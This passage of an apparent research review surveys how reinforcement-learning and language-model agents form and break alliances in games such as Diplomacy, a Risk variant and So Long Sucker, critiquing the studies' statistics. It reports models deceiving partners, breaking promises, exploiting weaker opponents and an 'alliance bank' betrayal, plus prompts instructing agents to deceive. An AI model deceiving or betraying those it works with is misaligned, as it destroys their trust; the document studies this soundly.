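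A preference for a group label can't easily explain the result, because players met members of their own group in both games, but only the savings game gave them a shared history of cooperating. A partner's past loyalty also influenced the inexperienced bargainers in Tremewan and Vanberg's study. In the models of resentment and appreciation, history changes what agents want, and in Robert Axelrod's tribute model, simulated states build up commitments to each other through their past interactions.

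Even so, no rival was making the factory players an offer. They could betray a partner only by keeping the money, and they always stood to gain 20 rupees by doing so. An experimenter could give language-model agents the same two games and raise that amount until they stopped paying back. If it took a larger amount after a shared first step, the difference would measure loyalty that neither a label nor a fixed weight on the partner's payoff could explain.

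## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning form alliances?

The loyal agents discussed so far had some regard for others written into their rewards. Learning agents usually start out rewarded only for their own scores, so they form alliances only if they learn by trial and error that doing so raises those scores. In the first experiments, they mostly didn't form alliances unless something enforced their promises.

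Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which three players compete for a fixed total, so any gain for one is a loss for the others. Two players can often do better by cooperating against the third, but each is tempted to let the other down. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. To find one, they hold the third player's behaviour fixed and look at the game that remains between the other two. It is a dilemma if:

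- both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- both prefer mutual cooperation to cooperating alone;
- each has a motive to defect, either greed (defecting on a cooperator pays more than cooperating) or fear (defecting is safer if the partner defects).

They drew 1,000 random games with two actions per player and tried 11 fixed behaviours for the third player in each. In 54% of the games, at least one of those behaviours put the other two in an alliance dilemma. The games all came from one simple symmetrical family, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such dilemmas are in other games.

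### Matching and Odd One Out

In two of these games, each player picks 0 or 1, and all three share the prize equally if they pick the same number. In Matching, if one player picks differently, the other two split the prize. In Odd One Out, the player who picks differently takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is 120 points and C always picks 0.

| Picks by A and B | Matching: A, B | Odd One Out: A, B |
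|---|---|---|
| Both pick 1 | 60, 60 | 0, 0 |
| A picks 1, B picks 0 | 0, 60 | 120, 0 |
| Both pick 0 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

In Matching, A and B should both pick 1, which earns them 60 each and leaves C with nothing. The learners instead ended up both picking 0, for 40 each. They used gradient learning, which repeatedly shifts an agent's probabilities slightly towards whichever choice currently earns more. If B picks 1 with probability y, A expects 60y from picking 1 and 60y + 40(1 − y) from picking 0, so picking 0 is better unless B is certain to pick 1. Each step towards 0 also makes picking 1 riskier for the partner, so the alliance breaks down unless both agents start out certain to pick 1.

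A and B fail to form an alliance in Odd One Out because each maximises its own reward. If they choose independently and follow the same rule while C picks 0, they do best by picking 0 three-quarters of the time, which earns them 45 each on average. Taking turns to be the odd one out would earn them 60 each. But if B picks 0 with probability z, A expects 120z from picking 1 and 40z from picking 0. B has the same incentive, so both drift towards always picking 1, and C collects the whole prize without having learned anything.

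Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to another player or discard one. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and tied players share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third and get half the prize each. The learners soon stopped giving chips, and the game ended in a three-way draw.

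Two learners did not become reliable partners for each other, but one could learn to cooperate with a partner that was reliable. When a simple program that copied the first learner's actions replaced the second learner, the first learned to give the program chips, and the two shut out the third.

### Adding contracts

Hughes and colleagues then let the agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game let them take only the agreed actions, so neither could break it. The agents still had to learn which deals to propose.

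Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair, and their rewards became more erratic during training. Contracts let the agents trust their partners, but they still had to choose those partners, as in the three-agent job.

A second version punished broken contracts instead of preventing them. Agents had six time steps to fulfill a contract and lost 1 point, equal to the whole prize, if they failed. This was harder to learn because agents at first acted almost at random and broke most of their contracts, which would likely have taught them never to sign any. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training, until they had learned to keep them. The agents first signed contracts not to give each other chips, and only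 later learned that contracts to exchange chips earned more reward. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners still sometimes broke their word.

### Learning to negotiate a team

Bachrach and colleagues gave learning agents a different problem, in which every deal was binding and the hard part was choosing a team and dividing the reward. Each of the five agents had a weight, usually about 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15.

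The agents negotiate in two environments. In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward, and the deal is made if every member accepts. If any member refuses, either another randomly chosen agent proposes or the game ends and no one gets anything. In Team Patches, the agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with several coloured patches. Each agent sets the share it demands, and a deal is made when the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward.

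In Propose-Accept, Bachrach and colleagues compared the learners with two hand-written bots. One divided rewards in proportion to each agent's weight, and the other in proportion to each agent's Shapley value, the average value that agent adds. The researchers put each bot in a group with four learners and compared its earnings with those of a learner in the same seat.

| Agent in the seat | Average share of the reward |
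|---|---|
| Learner | 20.3% |
| Shapley-proportional bot | 18.5% |
| Weight-proportional bot | 17.8% |

Five agents sharing one reward can't average more than 20% each, so the learners' figure must be slightly too high or come from an uneven mix of seats. The bots were also weak opponents, accepting an offer of exactly their target share only half the time and one 10 percentage points higher only about 62% of the time. Bachrach and colleagues claim only that the learners negotiate sensibly, and acknowledge that a better bot might beat them.

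The learners' splits came close to the Shapley value in both environments, although nothing in the training rewarded fairness. The match was poorer when some agents were much stronger than others. In those cases, strong agents still got more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than it would be under the Shapley value.

The pattern probably comes from the negotiation rules or from the difficulty of learning while the other agents are learning too. Two tests count against the simpler explanation that the agents couldn't work out how strong they were. A small neural network learned to predict the Shapley values of new games accurately, so the calculation isn't too hard for a network of that kind. Telling the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley value also left the pattern unchanged.

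Self-interested agents have no particular reason to reach the Shapley value exactly. Bachrach and colleagues derived an equilibrium for a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. In a game with two strong agents and three weak ones, this equilibrium gives each strong agent 31.5% and each weak one 12.4%, while the Shapley value gives them 30% and 13.3%. The equilibrium is slightly less equal than the Shapley value in this example, whereas the learners erred toward equality.

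Starting position also affected an agent's share. Bachrach and colleagues started the heaviest agent up to ten squares from the nearest patch, while the others started close to a patch. The heaviest agent's share fell sharply because the others had time to form a team before it arrived. The Shapley value doesn't account for starting position, since it depends only on which teams could succeed.

These agents had an easier problem than the ones in Matching or Gifting. Once a team agreed, the game gave every member its share, so no agent had to make a sacrifice without knowing whether its partner would reciprocate. An agent that made or accepted a good offer also received the reward in the same game, and reinforcement learning works best with that kind of feedback.

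### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) examined both kinds of promise. Their agents had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers added negotiation without training the agents further, so the agents did not learn to negotiate by trial and error.

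The agents negotiated through formal contracts that each covered one turn, whereas the language models that now play the game negotiate in ordinary sentences. Two agents could agree not to attack each other under one protocol, or agree on exact moves under the other. An agent judged each deal by simulating the next turn with and without it, and looked for deals that balanced the gains to both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that agreed on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as equally skilled agents that didn't communicate. Agreements not to attack raised the win rate by up to 56%.

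Kramár and colleagues then allowed agents to break contracts. One type of contract-breaking agent looked for its best move assuming its partner would keep the contract. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Some agents refused to make deals with an agent that broke a contract for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the contract-breaker's advantage. Others punished it by choosing moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the contract-breaker's. When these punishers outnumbered the contract-breakers, breaking contracts became a losing strategy.

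Kramár and colleagues also built a deviator that kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds against six punishers. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers. In the games where it broke a contract, it did so around turn 82 of 101 under the peace protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other protocol. This fits the earlier argument that in games with a single winner, an alliance lasts until the partners no longer need each other.

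The deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited for a strong position first, so betrayal may not have caused most of those wins. The punishers may not stay honest, because punishing puts them at some disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues found that they could gain slightly by changing their behaviour. The researchers had programmed these agents to punish, so the experiment shows that punishment works but not that learning agents would adopt it.

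### Learning to pay one another

Agents can also change a partner's incentives by giving it some of their own reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. One agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. If the first agent gave the second 2 points, both would be better off.

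Giving ordinary learners a "pay" action didn't reliably solve this. The payer loses points immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, usually several games later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same game, so the payer learns mostly from the lost points.

The agents that Yang and colleagues designed, known as LIO agents, learn a separate rule for payments:

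1. All the agents play a game and receive their rewards and payments.
2. The recipients update their behaviour.
3. The agents play again.
4. Each payer works out how its payments changed the recipients' behaviour and its own reward in the new game, subtracts the cost, and adjusts its payment rule.

With two agents, the total reward came close to the maximum of 9 (10 for the door minus 1 for the lever). With three agents, two of which had to pull the lever, it came close to the maximum of 8. In Cleanup, a game with apples and a polluted river, one of two agents took over the cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Late in training, the picker also began rewarding cleaning shots that missed, probably because its partner no longer missed and the picker had forgotten how to distinguish misses from hits.

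Yang and colleagues also proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This seems to conflict with Jackson and Wilkie's result, which *CoopEval* (2026) summarises as showing that side payments won't produce cooperation in that game if players commit to them separately. The results probably differ because an LIO agent's payments in the proof depend only on what the other agent does. It therefore can't make the offer that undermined cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's example, a promise to pay out even when it contributes itself.

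When an LIO agent played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and defected itself. Each player loses 2 points if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 3, so any payment above 1 point is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. A payment just above 1 would leave the learner barely better off than if both had defected. Recipients couldn't refuse payments, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using them to exploit others. Their games also had no rival recruiters, so the agents learned to pay for help but not to outbid anyone.

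### What newer work has confirmed and overturned

The LIO results have held up only partly. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, changing the size of the rewards during training, for example by steadily raising them. The agents faced the same dilemma throughout, but those trained with LIO cooperated much less in three of the four games. An incentive learned when cooperating loses an agent 1 point is far too small when it loses the agent 10.

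Altmann and colleagues propose payments based on the difference between two agents' rewards, so the payments grow and shrink with the stakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, this in effect swaps the payoffs of an exploiting agent and its partner, so neither gains by defecting. Cooperation persisted with only brief dips when the rewards changed. However, the agents have to report their rewards truthfully, and a false report can lead to an undeserved penalty.

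In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a 2025 study, trained language-model agents learned to steer opponents that were still learning, and exploited every type of opponent they met. They cooperated for longer with opponents that began by defecting, apparently because these opponents needed more encouragement before they could be exploited.

The most serious challenge to the pessimism of 2020 comes from Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, partly with the same ordinary learning algorithm that had failed in Gifting. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. These agents learned to cooperate without contracts or payments. Agents defected when they trained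 only against another learner or were told at the start which kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that meets many kinds of opponent has to learn during the game how each one plays and adapt. An opponent can exploit this by steering the agent into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and later training reinforces the result. The failures in Gifting may therefore have come partly from training learners only against one another. The copying program also suggests that training partners matter, since one dependable partner was enough to change what a learner did. But a two-player game can't show whether a pair of learners would ally against a third.

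*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) confirmed that two standard reinforcement learning methods end in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper's own method trains each agent only on rounds in which all the agents happened to choose the same action, so each learns which action would be best if everyone took it. Groups of up to 200 such agents shared a simulated fishery without exhausting it, although an agent that doesn't follow the method can exploit them.

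This kind of reasoning can't start an alliance in Matching or Odd One Out. If all three players pick the same number, each gets 40 points whichever number it is, so the method gives no reason to prefer either number. It would work in Matching if A and B applied it only to each other, because they would get 60 points each if both picked 1 and 40 each if both picked 0. But someone would first have to tell them they were a pair.

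## How do language-model agents make and break alliances?

The learning agents in the early experiments had to discover by trial and error that allies were useful. Language-model agents can skip that stage because their training text is full of alliances and betrayals. They readily propose pacts when a game lets them talk, but have more trouble finding a deal that the others will accept and keeping to it when nothing enforces it.

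### Deals that a vote makes binding

Agents in Ali's bargaining games don't need to trust each other, because the game pays out any plan that passes. Ali gives the full payoffs for one game with the Qwen model, in which a plan needed all three votes to pass. Before the proposer made its only offer, the group that would lose under the proposer's favourite plan could publicly ask for a different one.

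| Plan | Proposer | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan it requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group votes against the plan because it would get 33 points if the plan passed and 42 if it failed. The plan fails, and the proposer gets 41 points instead of the 77 it sought. The other compromise would have given all three groups more than no deal, and the proposer would have got 57 points, 16 more than it ended with.

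The model's offer suited a minimal winning coalition of two, but the game required all three votes. Under majority rule, the offer would have been right, because the proposer and the third group both gain from it and their two votes would have been enough.

The game allowed only the four fixed plans, which ruled out a side payment that could have saved the offer. If the proposer had given the requesting group 10 of its 77 points, the three would have received 67, 43 and 71. Each would have done better than with no deal, and the proposer would have done better than under either compromise.

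In all 60 games, the requesting group asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Ali ran each game twice, with and without the count of groups that would gain. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The failures therefore came from the proposer, although the voters had the easier job because each could see its own payoff with and without a deal. Putting the requested plan to the vote would have helped everyone every time, but the proposer made an offer that did so in only 31 of the 60 games with the count. In the game above, it made the same losing offer even when it could see that only two groups would gain.

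GPT-4.1 had a similar weakness in the earlier games, where unanimity prevented harmful deals but left most negotiations without an agreement when interests conflicted. Majority rule let through 15 harmful deals, and requiring all three representatives to agree would have blocked all of them, based on the votes already cast. Unanimity also raised the worst-off group's payoff by about 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over all the games, including some in which the groups' interests matched. But the model hardly adapted to the rule. Each game with conflicting interests had only one compromise that benefited everyone, and under unanimity the other two representatives never suggested it in 24 counter-offers.

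### Groupings that are stable on the agents' word

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* studied six agents that chose their own partners. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 and two on Llama 3, all 2024 versions that newer models have since surpassed. The agents formed groups to answer questions that required maths, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, agents could request to change groups, and one of them could move. An episode ended when no agent requested a move, or after 30 rounds.

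| How the agents chose | Episodes that ended stable | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt covering skills, costs and value per member | 73.2% | 86% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% |

Random groupings were stable 28.3% of the time. With the best prompt, stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

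These figures look much less impressive next to the paper's own payoff formula. A coalition takes the best score any member has in each skill, averages those scores, and subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the result equally. The paper illustrates this with three agents, each strong in a different skill:

| Coalition | Average best score | Coordination cost | Each member gets |
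|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The paper compares the first pair with the trio and concludes that the larger group is worse. It leaves out the option of working alone, which gives every agent more than twice the reward it would get in any pair, so no coalition should form.

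The six agents in the experiment would also each do better alone. By the formula, each would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, while even two agents with perfect scores in every skill would get only 0.32 each as a pair. The only Nash-stable grouping is therefore everyone working alone. Yet with the best prompt, the six agents ended up in 2.8 coalitions on average. For an average that low, at most about 36% of episodes can have ended with all six alone, so roughly half or more of the groupings that the study counted as stable were unstable by its own formula.

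The coalitions passed because the study tested stability by asking the agents whether they would rather be somewhere else and taking the majority of three answers. In 73.2% of episodes, the agents said they would stay. That may be useful to an operator who wants a team to stop reshuffling, but it doesn't show that the agents chose well. Some stayed when leaving would have brought a higher reward, more likely because they misjudged the payoffs than out of loyalty.

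The paper also proves that a stable grouping exists under certain conditions. One is that agents can reliably tell better coalitions from worse ones, which requires a margin of error below about 0.04, half the smallest difference in payoff. The models' measured margins were 0.14 to 0.22, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, as the paper acknowledges. Its weaker result predicts stability in at least 35% of episodes. Even without the theorem, a stable grouping exists here because working alone always counts as one.

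### Which promises language models break

In *Diplomacy*, players negotiate and then move their units simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025). To measure how reliably models keep their promises, they had each of four models play France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another compared them with the orders France gave next.

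| Share of promises broken | Defence or non-aggression | Staying out of a conflict | Attacking together | Supporting another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The overall average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises were burdensome, because they broke the ones that would most limit their freedom.

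Another possible explanation is that the models broke promises by mistake. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, while a joint attack or a supporting move requires the right order at the right moment. The study counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Those rejections are too few to explain most of the broken promises, but a model may also have lost track of what it had agreed to, because when choosing orders it could see only its own summary of the negotiation.

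Some of the "promises" may have been suggestions that nobody accepted, because GPT-4o's instructions listed phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's answers at three different settings matched 84% of the time, which Duffy and colleagues describe as moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

Kimi K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly because it broke simpler promises more often, including nearly half of its promises of defence or non-aggression. It also made far more promises to attack together than the other models did, and such promises tend to fail. But if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash and broken each type at its usual rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

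Kimi K2 also seemed to treat strong and weak opponents differently. In one game it ordered Italy, played by a weaker model, to pull back its armies, and later invaded even though Italy had complied. In another, facing OpenAI's o3, it surrendered Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have kept defending the city. o3 then took more of its territory. These two selected games illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

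Negotiation may have restrained o3 in the main benchmark. When the models couldn't negotiate, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2. When they could, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies, which would be loyalty, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

### Bargaining hard and cheating

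*Cooperate to Compete* covers more than 1,100 games of a simplified version of the conquest game *Risk*. Four players share a map of 12 territories and see only the territories they hold or border. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first player to do so wins. Once per turn, a player can start a private conversation of up to eight messages, but the game doesn't enforce any deals. A player can also place a few troops on another player's territory to help that player.

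Alliances can shift repeatedly within a single game. In one of the games, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue turned on Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, restored the alliance and accepted Blue's troops. Yellow betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won.

Forty students and faculty members also played 82 games, each against three language-model agents. Agents then played from the same starting positions. The middle column shows the average for six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

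| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The paper's summary describes people as significantly less reliable than the agents. The results don't support this for the average agent, since a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of negotiations that people closed, which is 73.5% in the introduction and 83.5% in the results.

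People differed from the agents more in what they agreed to. They won almost twice as often as the average agent while promising about a sixth as many troops per deal. The agents' larger promises fit the tension the paper describes between being helpful and playing to win. But Gemini 3.1 Pro promised even more troops than the average agent and won as often as people did, so generosity alone doesn't explain the average agent's lower win rate.

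The study then changed one thing at a time about how an agent negotiated:

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Talk to only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Push for better deals | 30.9% |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

The agent's wins fell by nearly half when it was shut out of negotiations, so the alliances helped it even though nothing enforced them. Talking to one opponent raised the share of agreements the agent kept from 70.6% to 77.0%. The agent also won less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

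An agent told to deceive won about 53 games over 162 starting positions, slightly more than the 50 won with either of the more straightforward approaches. The instruction changed what the agent said much more than whether it kept its deals. The share of negotiations in which it sent a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. An agent can mislead a partner about its objective and still do what it agreed to do that turn. Without any special instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the average agent, in 31.2% of negotiations, and also kept more of its agreements.

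These improvements came from changing one agent while its opponents stayed the same. Four players can't average more than a 25% win rate, so most of the advantage would disappear if they all adopted the same tactic.

### A game that requires betrayal

Betrayal is hardest to avoid in *So Long Sucker*, where only one of the four players can survive. Players take turns adding chips to piles, and a chip that matches the one below it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless another player gives them one. In *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, four models played 162 games in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of short games but 90% of long ones, while GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 67% to 10%.

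That comparison mixes two changes. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* gives separate results for games with and without talking, which show that the short games in the headline were silent and the long ones were not:

| Share of games won | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chips each, silent | 9% | 67% | 19% | 5% |
| Three chips each, talking | 35% | 33% | 16% | 16% |
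| Seven chips each, silent | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Seven chips each, talking | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In short games with talking, the two leading models were about level. In silent games, the ranking still reversed as games got longer, so something other than its messages evidently helped Gemini in long games. Talking may have helped it further, but there were only ten long games of each kind, so the difference between win rates of 70% and 90% is two wins. *SLS-Bench v1*, a ranking from the same project, describes its own results as "not rigorous".

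In one betrayal recorded in the messages, Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later, then announced that the bank had closed. GPT-OSS proposed alliances 156 times, compared with 23 for Gemini, but won far fewer of the long games.

The statistics on deception are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. The study counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini, but these are all uses of four expressions, including "obviously", "look at the board" and "as promised". An honest player would use them too. The study also found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public messages. It attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS, which, according to the same page, never recorded a private thought.

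Gemini behaved differently in 16 games against copies of itself. It never mentioned the bank, and it referred 377 times to a "rotation" in which players took fair turns. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* interprets this as evidence that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. The change in language is striking, but the even win rates in these games are not evidence for that interpretation, because four copies of a model would each win about a quarter of the time however they behaved.

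In a later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, members of the public played 605 complete games online, each against three AI players, and won 88.4% of them. The AI players shared the other 11.6% of wins, an average of 3.9% each. Gemini won 3.7% of its games, so it did about as well as the other models, though the article interprets its low win rate as deception that works on other models and fails on people. The AI players also attacked one another. When one captured a pile, it chose another AI player's chip to remove 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen at random among its three opponents.

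Readers who tried the online game said people won simply because the AI players were bad at it. Some reported that the models' announcements didn't match their moves, that they missed obvious captures, and that their illegal moves made chips vanish. One reader reported winning by capturing a pile whenever possible and otherwise playing on the largest pile. The developer replied that the online version used cheaper models than the original experiment. That answers the complaint for the January games but makes the comparison with people harder to interpret.

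### Facing a jury of former allies

*Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, describes a contest among eight models. In each round, the players speak in public, pair up for private conversations, and secretly vote one player out. When two remain, the eliminated players choose the winner, which gives players a reason to worry about whom they have betrayed.

A jury should make betrayal riskier, since the victims vote at the end. The secret ballot weakens this effect, because a player can vote out an ally and deny it afterwards. The jury also gives players a new reason to vote out a popular ally before the final. In one message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had to drop its closest ally, who was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". In another, DeepSeek R1 asked the jury to vote against a finalist for putting opportunism above loyalty. The developer selected such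 messages for entertainment, so they show that models use these arguments, but not how often.

How much a player gains by dropping a popular ally depends on how the game scores second place. The Elimination Game ranks models by where they finish, and its published points are consistent with a scale that falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for eighth. *Agent Island* (2026) has similar rules, with seven players and a jury, but describes its game as winner-take-all.

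Suppose three players remain. B would have a 20% chance of winning a final against its popular ally, and an 80% chance against the other player. If B can decide which of them goes:

| B's expected score | Keeps the ally | Drops the ally | Gain from betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner scores | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score depends on rank | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

An agent still gains from betrayal under rank scoring, but only a seventh as much. This difference can affect a language-model agent's choice only if its prompt explains how scoring works, because the agent has no other source of information about it.

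The Elimination Game measures how often models betray players they have talked to privately. Such betrayals are hard to avoid late in a game, because a player may have talked privately to everyone left and must still vote against someone. *SocialGym* (2026) uses a cleaner measure in two similar games, Survivor and Dead Last. It checks whether a model that has declared an alliance spares its ally at the next vote, and whether a model that has called for a joint vote against a player casts that vote itself.

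| Model | Spared its declared ally | Followed its own call to vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% of 322 | 92% of 319 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% of 75 | 89% of 257 |
| GPT-4o | 83% of 23 | 86% of 93 |
| Expected by chance | 73% | 25% |

The first column is only weak evidence of loyalty, because a player who votes at random will usually spare any particular ally. GPT-4o spared its ally about 19 times out of 23, and random voting would have produced about 17. The second column is much stronger evidence that models do what they say, and not all of the exceptions are betrayals. *SocialGym* reports that strong models tend to abandon their own call when it loses support and join another player's, while weak ones vote for someone nobody has named. Both measures cover only the next vote, so an agent that spares its ally in one round could still vote it out in the next.

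### How much is the game and how much is the model?

None of these games enforces promises between players, yet the measured rates of promise-keeping vary enormously.

| Game | What the players compete for | How often they kept their word |
|---|---|---|
| *Diplomacy* | Control of 18 supply centres | 49% to 65% of promises |
| *Cooperate to Compete* | Completing a secret objective first | 70% of agreements on average |
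| Survivor and Dead Last | Surviving the votes | 83% to 98% at the next vote |

Part of this variation arises because some promises are harder to keep than others. Voting as announced is easier than coordinating armies over several messages, so we can't infer from the figures which game makes agents more treacherous.

When only one player can win, every alliance must eventually end, but that doesn't explain as much betrayal as Duffy and colleagues measured. The deviator that Kramár and colleagues tuned for *Diplomacy* did best by keeping nearly all its contracts. Those were formal agreements, so the comparison is rough, but a language model that breaks a third to a half of its promises is probably breaking far more than the rules reward. Some of those broken promises will be due to mistakes and forgetfulness.

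Some of this behaviour may come from the prompt. Duffy and colleagues told the models to expand aggressively, achieve "world domination" and accept nothing less than 18 supply centres, although the study's score also rewarded survival and smaller gains in territory. After each negotiation, the software also prompted the models to record what they had agreed to and whether they intended to do it, which presents breaking a promise as a normal option. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the first rule in the prompt is that only one player can win, and the tool for starting a conversation is called "Collude". Adding an instruction to deceive raised the deception rate by 62 percentage points, while the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the average agent differed by only 11 points.

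Stable differences between models also matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 had the same goal and position in *Diplomacy*, but one broke its promises of defence or non-aggression two and a half times as often as the other. The range was even wider in Wyse and colleagues' trading game, which had no single-winner rule to turn players against each other. However, a model's behaviour can change with its opponents, as Gemini's did when it played against itself, so a rate measured against one set of players may not hold for another.

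Only Ali's games with GPT-4.1 changed the rules while keeping the model the same. The new rule blocked harmful deals, but the model did not learn to propose better ones. Those deals were binding, so the games could not show whether the model would break its promises. A direct test of how rewards affect promise-keeping would run a game like *Cooperate to Compete* in two versions, one with a single winner and one in which surviving allies share the prize. If the same models kept many more agreements in the second version, the reward structure would be responsible for the difference. *Cooperate to Compete* proposes penalties for breaking deals as a next step.

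The studies here also didn't test any model released in the second half of 2026. Even those published in August and November used older ones. Better models should make fewer invalid moves and forget fewer agreements, so they would keep a larger share of their promises. They should also be better at recognizing when breaking a promise would benefit them.

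## Can one agent persuade another to join it?

An agent with no reward to offer can still try to persuade another to join it. In the three-agent job, C could give B information about A, argue that B should switch, or point out that most other agents have already joined C. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches on language models, but they mostly asked the models to pick an answer or state an attitude, and seldom to change teams.

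### True and false information

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how well Claude models cope with a liar. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

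As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%. Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, stayed near 85%.

In the other test, known as a hidden profile, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

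Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in between 17% and 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach the right majority 31% of the time, so the other models' groups did little better than guessing, and some did worse.

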